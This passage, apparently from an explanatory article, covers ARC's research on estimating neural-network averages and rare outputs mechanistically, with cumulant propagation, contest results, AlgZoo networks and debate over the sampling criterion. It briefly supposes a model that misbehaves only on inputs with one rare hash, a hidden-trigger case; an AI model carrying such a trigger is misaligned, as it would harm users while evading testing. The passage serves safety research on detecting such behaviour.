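A small network shows where the errors come from. Suppose the first hidden layer has two neurons, which receive x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both values have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, each neuron has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Each is positive half the time, so step 3 estimates their covariance as 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

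A neuron in the second hidden layer subtracts one of these from the other. By the formulas, the difference has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. If it were normal, applying ReLU would give an average of 0.399 × √0.382 ≈ 0.246. The true average is 0.178, so the estimate is 38% too high, mainly because the difference isn't close to normal. It is exactly zero whenever both neurons are switched off, which happens 35% of the time.

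In a network of width 256, each neuron adds up 256 such terms instead of two. Sums of many weakly related terms are close to normal, so the method becomes more accurate as networks get wider. Raising K and tracking the remaining departures from normality improves accuracy further. Step 3 approximates ReLU with a series of polynomials fitted to each neuron's bell curve, and a general formula turns the cumulants before ReLU into the cumulants after it.

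In a network of large width n, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so leaving out its higher powers adds little error. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink with width, so leaving out its higher powers would cause an error that remains however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore treat such terms separately. When they turned off this adjustment and a related one for odd K, the error stopped falling with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

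### What the theorems guarantee

With cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. Higher orders take more computation because there is a third-order cumulant for every triple of neurons, a fourth-order one for every group of four, and so on. Wu and colleagues also found a "factorised" version, which stores these large arrays of cumulants as products of smaller arrays and gives the same answer. The table shows the largest term in the number of operations for a ReLU network with L hidden layers.

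| Highest order K | Error proportional to | Basic version | Factorised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | 4n²L | same |
| 2 | 1/n² | 7n³L | same |
| 3 | 1/n³ | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² |

The first theorem shows that the basic version can reach a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same order of time as sampling. The table shows why. The least favourable case for the basic version is when the error has to be slightly below 1/n². Order 2 may not be accurate enough, so the basic version uses order 3, which takes about n⁴ operations. Sampling also takes about n⁴ operations, because it needs about n² runs of n² operations each. If the error has to be 1/n³ instead, order 3 still suffices, but sampling needs n times as many runs.

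According to the second theorem, the factorised version takes time of order n/ε², so it is faster than sampling by a factor of the width n. This speedup requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². For less accurate estimates, there are no large third-order tables to factorise.

Both theorems are about the average over random weights, with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows without limit. The proofs also assume a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect that they could extend the proofs. The matching sampling principle is stronger because it covers every compute budget for a given architecture. Nobody knows whether the method can match sampling when the width stays fixed while the required error keeps shrinking, or when the number of layers keeps growing.

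### Measurements at realistic widths

Theorems of this kind leave out constant factors, which could be enormous. Wu and colleagues therefore tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. They obtained the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of operations. With 4 hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at K = 4, the highest order tried. Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

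The method is less accurate on deeper networks because each layer's approximation errors carry over into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. By that formula, going from 2 to 8 hidden layers at K = 4 multiplies the error by 4⁴ = 256. It also multiplies the compute needed for the factorised version by about 16, but only quadruples the compute for a single run. Relative to sampling, the method therefore loses a factor of about 256 × 4 = 1,024, which is roughly its whole advantage at 2 layers.

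In narrow networks the method does poorly, and tracking more cumulants can even make it worse.

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run the network on inputs spread more evenly than random ones, can be a stronger competitor than plain sampling. Wu and colleagues tried a standard version and found that it improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. This is much less than cumulant propagation gained in shallow networks, but large enough to affect the comparison where cumulant propagation and plain sampling performed similarly.

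On graphics processors, cumulant propagation also generally compared less favourably with sampling in running time than in operation count, though it still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers. Most of the time went on a small fraction of the operations, which the researchers had programmed inefficiently. Their operation counts leave out redundant work that the current code does but better code could skip. They expect a better implementation to close most of the gap between the two measures, which is plausible, but for now the advantage in deeper networks is mainly in operation count.

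### A contest to do better

Because depth was the main weakness, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Entrants submit a program that receives a random network's weights and must estimate the average of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed number of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

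An entry's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with any share below a tenth counting as a tenth. Lower scores are better. Above that minimum, an entrant who uses plain sampling can't improve the score by drawing more samples, because doubling the number of samples halves the error but doubles the share of the budget used.

The first main round, Phase 1, used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, four times as deep as in the warm-up. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced $50,000 in prizes for the round. Sampling did better at this depth. The best methods tended to be variations of it, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The table compares some results from the public leaderboard.

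| Method in Phase 1 | Score (millionths) |
|---|---|
| Covariance propagation, supplied as an example | 6.62 |
| A modified form of cumulant propagation | 1.65 |
| Plain sampling | 0.647 |
| A fixed set of evenly spread input directions | 0.155 |

The first figure comes from *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, a write-up of an entry that improved on plain sampling. The second comes from *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*. The team entered the method because they wanted to try something more mechanistic, and they acknowledge that it didn't do well.

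*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes the last entry. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the entry can calculate the effect of the input's length exactly and only has to estimate the average over directions. It runs every network on the same directions, chosen in advance to cover the sphere evenly. This uses a fact about the architecture but nothing about the particular weights, so it is much closer to sampling than to an explanation of the network.

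Other entrants combined the two approaches. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) runs sampled inputs through the first 31 layers and uses formulas for the last one. Formulas are most reliable there because their errors can't accumulate through later layers.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the published methods after entering the contest himself. In jamesrahenry's account, one team tested how much better the formulas could get by replacing each approximation inside them with its true value. Even a perfect version of the standard method would have come only about fifth. If so, the analytic entries lost because of what they tracked, and more careful programming wouldn't have saved them.

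The public leaderboard is weak evidence about the best entries, though. The organisers removed two top entries whose scores no known technique could explain. The entry that then took first place was about five times better than evenly spread directions should allow with the same amount of computation, and its method is unpublished. The 50 public test networks also appear to have been unusually easy. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on networks that the entrants hadn't seen.

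### Wider networks reverse the ranking

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, with a width of 1,024 and 16 layers. They said this was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. It reduces L/n from 1/8 to 1/64. If the error of cumulant propagation is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, it falls by a factor of 8³ = 512 for K = 3, while the error of sampling with a given number of runs stays about the same.

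*Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, describes an entry that ranked about tenth in September. The entry tracks third-order cumulants and scored 0.0054 millionths, about 200 times better than the 1.2 millionths that 504aldo measured for sampling. The covariance propagation supplied with the contest scored 0.39 millionths, so it now beat sampling too.

The published third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget at this size. 504aldo reduced this to a quarter of the budget in several steps. The largest saving came from an exact rearrangement of the calculation that needs fewer matrix multiplications. A faster way of multiplying matrices also helped, as did storing older information more compactly. Each layer adds departures from normality that the method has to carry through all the later layers, but after several layers these can be approximated with far fewer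 numbers.

Another improvement is harder to classify. 504aldo found that part of the fourth-order information was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant for each layer. Fitting these constants on eight public networks roughly halved the error with almost no extra computation. 504aldo doesn't know why the relationship holds. The method therefore relies on the assumption that new networks will resemble the eight, and Winer's rule for mechanistic estimates excludes this kind of inference. ARC makes a similar distinction in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. It awards a separate prize for methods that improve its understanding, and is less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants.

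The leading entries are better still. One had a slightly lower error than 504aldo's and used only 16% of the budget. 504aldo doesn't know how the leading entries work, so it isn't yet clear whether they analyse the weights, sample, or do both. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, and the final ranking will depend on networks that nobody has tested on.

Together, the two rounds give more evidence about how the shape of the networks affects the results than about which approach is better in general. The organisers chose the second shape to suit cumulant methods, so a win for those methods would not show that they had solved the problem of depth.

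### Rare outputs of random networks

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events. They replaced the last ReLU in networks of width 256 with a step function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding that threshold. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 inputs.

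Sampling with 5,695 runs does worse than always answering zero once the probability falls below 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to match that. Cumulant propagation remained the best method tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. Below that, none of the methods did much better than answering zero.

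The comparison included two intermediate methods, which use samples to estimate the distribution of the input to the threshold, then calculate how much of it lies above 3. One measures only the mean and variance and assumes a bell curve. The other also measures the third cumulant and did better. Cumulant propagation beat both, so calculating the third cumulant from the weights was more accurate than measuring it from samples.

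Small departures from normality matter far more in the tails than in the middle. If a neuron's input has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1, the usual first correction to the bell curve is

(0.1/6) × (3² − 1) × φ(3) ≈ 0.0006.

Under the bell curve alone, the probability of exceeding 3 is 0.00135, so this small skew raises it by 44%. The same correction leaves the average output of a ReLU unchanged. A method that is good enough for estimating averages can therefore be quite wrong about the probability of rare events.

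Dangerous events may also require several conditions at once. A simple version of this problem is to estimate what share of inputs lies in all of k random half-spaces, where each half-space is one side of a random plane through the origin. If the conditions were independent, the share would be 1/2ᵏ. But two random planes in 256 dimensions are typically not quite perpendicular, which can change the probability of meeting both conditions by about 4%. With 30 planes there are 435 such pairs, and sampling would take about a billion runs to find one input that meets all 30 conditions.

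Wu and colleagues suggest also looking beyond neural networks to investigate the broader conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match any other method. One of their examples is the permanent of a matrix. To calculate it, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplies the entries in each choice, and adds up the products. A large matrix has far too many products to list, but one can estimate the permanent by sampling choices at random, because it equals the average product times the number of possible choices.

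### What changes when a network learns

A network with random weights has no learned structure for an explanation to point out. Cumulant propagation uses no advice and relies on the weights being unrelated to each other, a property that training gradually removes. The results therefore show that an estimator can meet ARC's criterion when there is nothing to explain. This is a real achievement because sampling is hard to beat, but it doesn't test whether explanations of trained networks can meet the criterion. In the mail filter, for example, training arranged the weights to block invoices, and a method that treated them as random would probably miss that.

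Wu and colleagues also used covariance propagation to train a small network. They trained a "student" of width 8 to imitate a "teacher", a random network of width 16. In ordinary training, each step estimates the student's average error from a batch of sampled inputs and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Their alternative, mechanistic distillation, estimates the error by covariance propagation, without running the student on any inputs. Each step took about as many operations as a step of ordinary training with a batch of 36 inputs.

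Both students learned to imitate the teacher, but ordinary training worked slightly better. One possible reason is that the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Another is that sampling estimates are too high on one step and too low on another, so their errors partly cancel during training. The error of covariance propagation has no random part, so it can push the weights in the same wrong direction step after step. The networks were also very narrow, which doesn't suit covariance propagation.

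For larger trained networks, Wu and colleagues propose splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder. Cumulant propagation would handle the remainder. They expect that finding the structured part will require the training history, and they haven't yet built such a method.

### Rare outputs of trained language models

Wu and Hilton had already studied rare events in small trained transformers. They asked how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next when the input tokens were drawn independently from a specified distribution. They compared two kinds of method against plain sampling, using about 65,000 model calls for each method.

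Importance sampling looks for inputs that produce the rare output. One version uses gradients to find which tokens would raise the rare output's score, and samples those tokens more often at each position. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the rare output a high score. Both then reweight the results to correct for sampling these inputs more often than they would normally occur.

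Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and estimates how often a rare output would occur, even if it never appears in those runs. The simplest version subtracts the highest score from the target output's score on each input, fits a bell curve to these differences and calculates how much of the curve lies above zero. A more elaborate version splits each of the model's final activations into two parts that it assumes are independent. It can then combine the first part from one input with the second part from any other, so 65,000 runs provide over 4 billion combinations.

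Importance sampling did best, extrapolation came second and plain sampling came last. The test suited importance sampling, because in small models with independently drawn tokens, gradients are a good guide to which inputs will produce the output. Once importance sampling finds such inputs, it bases its estimate on outputs the model has produced. Extrapolation has to assume something about the shape of a distribution far beyond the observed values, and this can easily go wrong because even a small skew can greatly change the tail of a bell curve.

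Extrapolation outperformed plain sampling, so it would pass a criterion that requires only that. It would fail the stronger versions ARC is considering, which also require the estimator to outperform importance sampling. It is also only partly mechanistic, because it measures the activations on sampled inputs instead of deriving them from the weights.

Importance sampling helps estimate the probability of a rare output only if it finds inputs that produce that output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash, so importance sampling fails here. But anyone who recognises the function can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of a given hash at 2⁻²⁵⁶. If a model misbehaved only on inputs with one particular hash, the same reasoning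 would give the probability of misbehaviour, even though no one could produce an example.

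## Results on small trained networks

ARC released AlgZoo in January 2026 to provide test cases for explaining trained networks. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Any large language model can do the same tasks, so ARC considers explaining these networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model.

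ARC thinks researchers who want full understanding have worked too much on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. The largest network ARC claims to understand more or less fully has 32 parameters.

### The second-largest number

AlgZoo has four families of networks, one for each task. ARC has spent by far the longest on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.3, 1.7, −0.5, 1.1, the right answer is "fourth". Gross and colleagues proved accuracy bounds for transformers on a slightly easier task, finding the largest number.

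The networks are recurrent, meaning that they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. With d hidden neurons and a sequence x₀, …, xₙ₋₁, the computation is

h₀ = 0,

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ) for t = 0, …, n − 1,

scores = W_oh hₙ.

Here hₜ is the list of the d neurons' activations after the network has read t numbers. The matrix W_hi feeds in the new number, W_hh carries over the old activations, and W_oh turns the final activations into one score for each position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. The network has d + d² + nd weights and no other parameters. The target is the network's accuracy on inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

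ARC describes three of these networks in detail. It also used what it learned about each one to write a better network by hand.

| | 10 parameters | 32 parameters | 432 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Length of sequence | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Accuracy of the trained network | 99.99% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Mechanistic estimate against sampling | Far better | About equal | No adequate estimate |
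| Fully understood? | Yes | More or less | No |
| Accuracy of the hand-built network | 100% | 99.99% | 99% |

### Ten parameters

With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. The hand-built network finds it with these weights:

W_hi = (+1, −1), W_hh = (−1, +1; +1, −1), W_oh = (+1, −1; −1, +1),

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. Suppose the inputs are 1.5 and 0.4. After the first number, the activations are (1.5, 0), because ReLU replaces −1.5 with zero. In the second step, W_hh turns these into (−1.5, 1.5) and the new number adds (0.4, −0.4), which gives (−1.1, 1.1), or (0, 1.1) after ReLU. The scores are −1.1 and 1.1, so the network correctly picks the second number. In general, its scores are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so it is always right.

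Training produced a network close to the hand-built one. Each neuron can be rescaled without changing the network's output, by multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and adjusting the others to compensate. After ARC did this, the trained network had the same input weights as the hand-built one, and its other weights had the same signs but different sizes. The trained network's recurrent weights have the form W_hh = (−p, q; r, −s), where p and s are at most 1 and q and r are at least 1.

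What matters is the difference Δ between the score for the second position and the score for the first. It should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. If x₀ is positive, only the first neuron is active after the first step, and after the second step the activations are ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀) and ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁). Then Δ is minus c₁ times the first activation plus c₂ times the second, where c₁ and c₂ are positive numbers that come from the output weights. There are three cases:

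- If x₁ is below p·x₀, only the second neuron is active, and Δ = c₂(r·x₀ − x₁). This is positive, as it should be, because x₁ is smaller than x₀.
- If x₁ is above r·x₀, only the first neuron is active, and Δ = −c₁(x₁ − p·x₀). This is negative, which is again correct.
- If x₁ is in between, both neurons are active, and Δ = (c₁p + c₂r)·x₀ − (c₁ + c₂)·x₁.

Inputs where x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal all fall into the case where both neurons are active. In that case, the network is always right only if the coefficients c₁p + c₂r and c₁ + c₂ are exactly equal. A negative x₀ leads to three similar cases with q and s. The input plane therefore has six regions, and Δ is linear in each.

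ARC found that in both regions with close calls, the two coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The error rate follows from this by geometry. The network switches its answer along a line that should be at exactly 45 degrees but is off by about 1/4,096 of a radian, and it is wrong for inputs between the two lines. There is one such sliver for positive inputs and one for negative ones, so together they take up 1/2,048 of a radian. All directions are equally likely under this input distribution, and a full circle has 2π radians, so the error rate is

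1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the rate that ARC measured by running the network.

### Scoring the explanation

This estimate takes only a few operations. According to ARC, sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close to the true accuracy. Guessing 100% would also have been within 1 part in 13,000, so the error rate is the more impressive result. By the formula for rare events, 13,000 runs would produce one error on average, and estimating the error rate to within 10% would take 1.3 million. The explanation could give a much more precise figure with almost no extra computation, since this only requires calculating the two coefficients more exactly.

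ARC also scored the explanation by surprise accounting. The calculation was essentially exact, so nearly all the surprise comes from the explanation itself:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 regions without close calls | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the 2 regions with close calls | 22 |
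| Total | 40 |

Rescaling the neurons and working out the shape of the regions added nothing, since neither step depends on a coincidence in the weights. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about 40 bits of optimisation, because it probably had to make the coefficients almost equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

The count slightly overstates the coincidences. In the regions where only one neuron is active, which coefficient is larger depends on whether a recurrent weight is above or below 1, and ARC had already counted that. Without those 4 bits, the total is 36. The difference hardly matters, because nobody knows to within 4 bits how much optimisation the training applied.

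### Why checking every region stops working

ARC calls its analysis of the 10-parameter network "pretty brute force" because it checked the six regions more or less one by one. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, and each combination that can occur has its own linear function. Two neurons over two steps allow at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations, while sixteen neurons over ten steps allow up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. Most of these never occur, but the number of regions generally grows exponentially with the number of steps.

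This rules out the method under either way of scoring. If each weight takes up 32 bits, the 432-parameter network takes up 13,824 bits, and training can't have applied more optimisation than that. An explanation that requires one check per region exceeds this limit if there are more than 13,824 regions, so it couldn't count as a full understanding even if every check were correct.

The computation grows just as fast, while sampling still takes little. One run of the 432-parameter network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications. A million runs take under 3 billion, which is little work for an ordinary computer, and the resulting estimate of the network's accuracy has a typical error of about 0.02 percentage points. A method that has to go through an astronomical number of regions can't match this with any reasonable amount of computation.

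### Thirty-two parameters

For the network with four neurons and three inputs, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. In the hand-built network for two numbers, for instance, changing the sign of both inputs swaps the roles of the two neurons. The three regions with positive x₀ are therefore mirror images of the three with negative x₀, so checking three regions is enough. In a trained network such symmetries hold only roughly, so using them saves computation but makes the estimate less accurate.

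ARC has two mechanistic estimates of this network's accuracy, which rely on different sets of symmetries and so take different amounts of computation. Both roughly match the efficiency of sampling when their error is averaged over copies of the network with noise added to the weights. Sampling is hard to match here because it takes so little computation. One run of the network takes 56 multiplications, and about 150 runs are enough to find an accuracy of 98.5% with a typical error of one percentage point. An estimator with the same error therefore has to finish within about 8,300 multiplications.

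ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it was with the 10-parameter one. The analysis still showed how to improve the network. The hand-built version gets about 1 sequence in 10,000 wrong, compared with about 1 in 67 for the trained version. But people found the symmetries by studying one network, and ARC is looking for an algorithm that could do similar analysis on much larger ones.

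### What ARC found in the 432-parameter network

With 16 neurons and ten inputs, ARC could no longer go through the regions, even with the help of symmetries. It looked instead for features, meaning simple quantities that the neurons keep track of. It first noticed that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. Their weights are close to +1, −1 or 0, and if one rounds them, the two neurons change at each step as follows:

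new neuron 2 = old neuron 2 + old neuron 4,

new neuron 4 = ReLU(new input − old neuron 2 − old neuron 4).

An invented sequence shows what this computes.

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The sum of the two neurons is always the largest number so far (or zero, if all have been negative). Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest input, and neuron 4 holds how much the latest input exceeded it by. This works because ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, so the network can compute a maximum using only sums and ReLU.

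Neuron 7 builds on this by subtracting the latest input from the running maximum, which gives how far the latest input falls short. Neuron 6 does the same, except that its maximum leaves out the input just before the latest one. Neuron 1 combines the other four neurons, and its maximum leaves out the input two steps before the latest.

A leave-one-out maximum, the largest number in a sequence when one number is ignored, is useful for this task. In the sequence 3, 9, 4, 7, ignoring the 3, the 4 or the 7 leaves the maximum at 9, but ignoring the 9 lowers it to 7. Comparing these maximums therefore shows the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest. ARC extended the pattern to a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums with 22 neurons and gets 99% of sequences right.

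### Why the explanation is still incomplete

Many interpretability papers would present a result like this as a success. It identifies what five neurons compute, derives this from the weights and leads to a working network. ARC gives three reasons why it isn't enough:

- Only those five neurons have such simple connections. Most of the remaining 11 are connected to many others, and ARC hasn't worked out what they do.
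- The hand-built network has more neurons than the trained one, and ARC can't say which of its neurons correspond to most of the trained network's neurons. The trained network may do much of the task in another way.
- The weights are only close to +1, −1 and 0. Rounding them introduces errors that ARC hasn't accounted for, and these matter more for neurons that build on several others.

ARC can't use what it knows about the trained network to estimate its accuracy adequately. If someone used the hand-built network as a model of the trained one and estimated the accuracy at 99%, they would be 3.7 percentage points above the true figure of 95.3%. Running the trained network on 33 sampled inputs gives an equally good estimate.

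ARC has issued a public challenge to produce a mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy that matches sampling. It expects a solution to combine features like the running maximums with the region-by-region approach, and to be mostly algorithmic. ARC would consider a solution for this network a major research breakthrough, as it would for most of the other larger networks in AlgZoo.

### Detailed descriptions from readers

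One of the readers of the forum LessWrong who soon took up the challenge found that three quantities nearly determine what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous step: the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. A formula based on these quantities accounted for 99.2% of the variance, although it did less well on some subsets of the data. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this pattern, and it remained unclear how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, which it has to report.

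Another reader, Martin Keane, described much more of the network. He grouped the neurons by behaviour, including "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged accuracy. In his account, the activations follow a spiral as the network processes the sequence, and the output weights convert the position along the spiral into a position in the sequence. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. The network needs it because the activations in the two cases are otherwise very similar.

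Hilton, who wrote the AlgZoo post, asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy. He wrote that that would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them, but he thought Keane seemed to be getting close.

Keane replied with an analysis that used the weights. He found that the largest number mostly determines which neurons are on in the steps after it. Once that pattern is known, the remaining steps are linear, and one can multiply their matrices into a single matrix. Each pair of positions for the largest and second-largest numbers has its own matrix, which makes 90 in all. These matrices are also simple. When the largest number comes first, three dimensions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores. Keane wasn't sure that he had done what Hilton asked, and his reply gave no estimate of the accuracy.

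When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The errors in ordinary use must therefore come from the other eight numbers, which his 90 matrices leave out. An accuracy estimate based only on those matrices would presumably be 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high and no better than an estimate from about 20 sample runs. To do better, one would have to calculate from the weights how often the eight smaller numbers change the answer.

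A description of how a network gets the right answer can therefore be detailed and largely correct without showing how often the network gets it wrong. A reader could easily find Keane's account convincing, and it might well help someone predict the answer for a sequence with two clear leaders. Asking for an accuracy estimate exposed this gap, which judging the account by either of those criteria would not have done.

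### A claim to have solved it

In the summer of 2026, ARC's returning executive director set out the organisation's plans in *Returning to ARC*. In the comments below it, someone from ARC wrote that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. This standard sounds stricter than the one behind the earlier claim to understand the 10-parameter network, probably because ARC now wants methods that could work on frontier models given enough computation, whereas people analysed the 10-parameter network by hand.

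A commenter in the same discussion claimed to have already explained the 432-parameter network with a tool called ATLAS. According to the commenter's AI-written summary, the network makes mistakes only when two numbers next to each other in the ranking are too close to tell apart. Adding up these mistakes supposedly gives an accuracy of 0.953019, which exactly matches the sampled figure.

An exact match is a reason for doubt, because a sampled figure has random error. Even a billion runs would leave a typical error of about 0.000007, enough to change the last two of those six decimals. Both figures may have come from the same runs, in which case ATLAS would have sorted the observed mistakes by cause without deducing from the weights how often they occur. This is hard to check because the code is private. The summary also omits how much computation the method needs compared with sampling,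 so even a correct figure would not show that the method meets the challenge.

As of early October 2026, nobody else appears to have published a solution to the AlgZoo challenge. ARC's prize contest, which has attracted far more entries, concerns networks with random weights. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the contest's ultimate goal, "and remarkably hard". A convincing solution to the AlgZoo challenge would have to include its error and operation count, and work on more than one network. ARC has released five others for that purpose, with the same architecture but trained from different random seeds.

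## The case for and against requiring explanations to match sampling

The argument for ARC's criterion has six main premises:

1. If an explanation gives the reason for a value, one can calculate the value from it.
2. Sampling is the right method to compete with, because it requires no understanding of the model.
3. Every systematic deviation from a simple estimate has a compact structural reason.
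4. An algorithm can find that reason for about the cost of training the model.
5. People don't have to be able to read it.
6. What we need to know is an average over a stated distribution of inputs.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. ARC's critics have mostly attacked the claims that reasons always exist, that finding them is feasible, and that real inputs will fit the scheme. Objections called new below don't come from published criticism.

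### Getting from a reason to a number

Wu and colleagues compare the task to a definite integral. One could estimate the average of x² for x between 0 and 1 by squaring 10,000 random numbers from that range and averaging the results, with a typical error of 0.003. Calculus gives exactly 1/3 in one line. Many integrals have no such formula, but a series that quickly approaches the right value is nearly as good, and they hope for something similar with neural networks.

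The hash function SHA-256 is a good test of the premise because every step of its mechanism is public. Suppose we ask what share of all 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit messages have a hash whose first bit is 1. If the hashes behave like coin tosses, the share typically differs from one half by about 10⁻³⁹, so answering "half" is more accurate than an estimate from any feasible number of samples.

Now suppose we ask the same question about 1,024 particular messages, and the answer happens to be 49%. The only known way to find this out is to hash each message. This suggests a new objection, that a complete account of a mechanism may give us no quicker way to find a value than running the mechanism.

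ARC would reply that there is no reason for the 49%, as with the circuit whose output depends on only 10 input bits. An estimator that starts from 50% still does better than sampling, so the hash function meets the criterion, even though the explanation accounts only for the 50%.

This reply makes the premise close to a definition. ARC holds that if an estimator given the advice still does worse than sampling, the advice can't have been a full structural explanation. A failed estimate would then show only that the explanation was incomplete, so it couldn't refute the premise. It could still be false that every network has an explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling.

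Chess is a harder test, because nobody thinks the results of games are random. If one chess network beats another in 55% of games, playing 10,000 games gives this figure with a typical error of half a percentage point. Suppose that a game lasts 80 moves and each move takes one run of a network. The 10,000 games then take 800,000 runs, and an estimator must be as accurate using the same amount of computation. A strong player who studied both networks might correctly say that one wins more often because it is better at endgames. By ARC's standard, this explains which network wins more often but not the 55% figure, because calculating that would also require knowing how often games reach an endgame, how much the advantage is worth, and how far weaknesses elsewhere cancel it.

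Commenting in 2026 on David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), someone who had recently returned to ARC made the more specific prediction that a mechanistic estimator should be able to deduce that a network is, say, 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen. The estimator should also be more accurate than someone who plays out games. A year earlier, ARC had been prepared to treat the value of a queen as a brute fact that needed no explanation. The new position is bolder and easier to test, though ARC is a long way from testing it if it can't yet explain a network with 432 parameters.

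### Why sampling is the method to match

Before adopting the criterion, ARC had no benchmark that showed when its estimates were good enough. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* similarly recommends the criterion because earlier goals for interpretability, such as "complete reverse-engineering", were too vague to check. Anyone who can run a model can sample it, so an estimate that is worse than sampling with the same compute is not useful as an estimate.

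ARC's belief that explanations can always reach this standard draws partly on *Worse Than Random* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that if a random method beats a fixed one, the fixed method must be unusually stupid, and whoever knows why can design a better fixed method. For instance, entering random codes into a four-digit lock works better than entering 0000 again and again, because it repeats codes less often. Entering each code once, in order, avoids repeats entirely and takes about 5,000 attempts on average, compared with 10,000 for random codes. Similarly, if an estimator does worse than sampling, some fact about the model must have caused the error, and one could give the estimator that fact as advice.

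A new objection is that we often know a fixed method might fail without knowing how. Suppose the supplier of the mail filter finds out which 1,000 messages the head of IT uses for testing and makes the filter behave well on those. Testing on random messages protects her even if she doesn't know what the supplier did, but she knows nothing that would help her design a better fixed test. ARC's estimator is given the missing knowledge as advice, so the principle can still hold. But this reply depends on whether the advice exists and how hard it is to find.

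Most theorists believe that any efficient randomised algorithm has an efficient deterministic equivalent, but this gives ARC's principle only limited support. The usual way to construct the equivalent is to replace random numbers with numbers that merely look random. ARC counts that as sampling too, so its principle requires more than this kind of replacement.

ARC's own researchers have objected that plain sampling is too weak a baseline. In the earlier example of a model that flags every number above 3, with inputs from a standard bell curve, plain sampling needs about 74,000 runs to estimate the share of flagged inputs to within 10%. Importance sampling, which draws inputs from a bell curve centred on 3 and then reweights them, needs about 340. A mechanistic estimator that took as much computation as 3,000 runs would easily meet ARC's criterion but still use about nine times as much computation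 as importance sampling.

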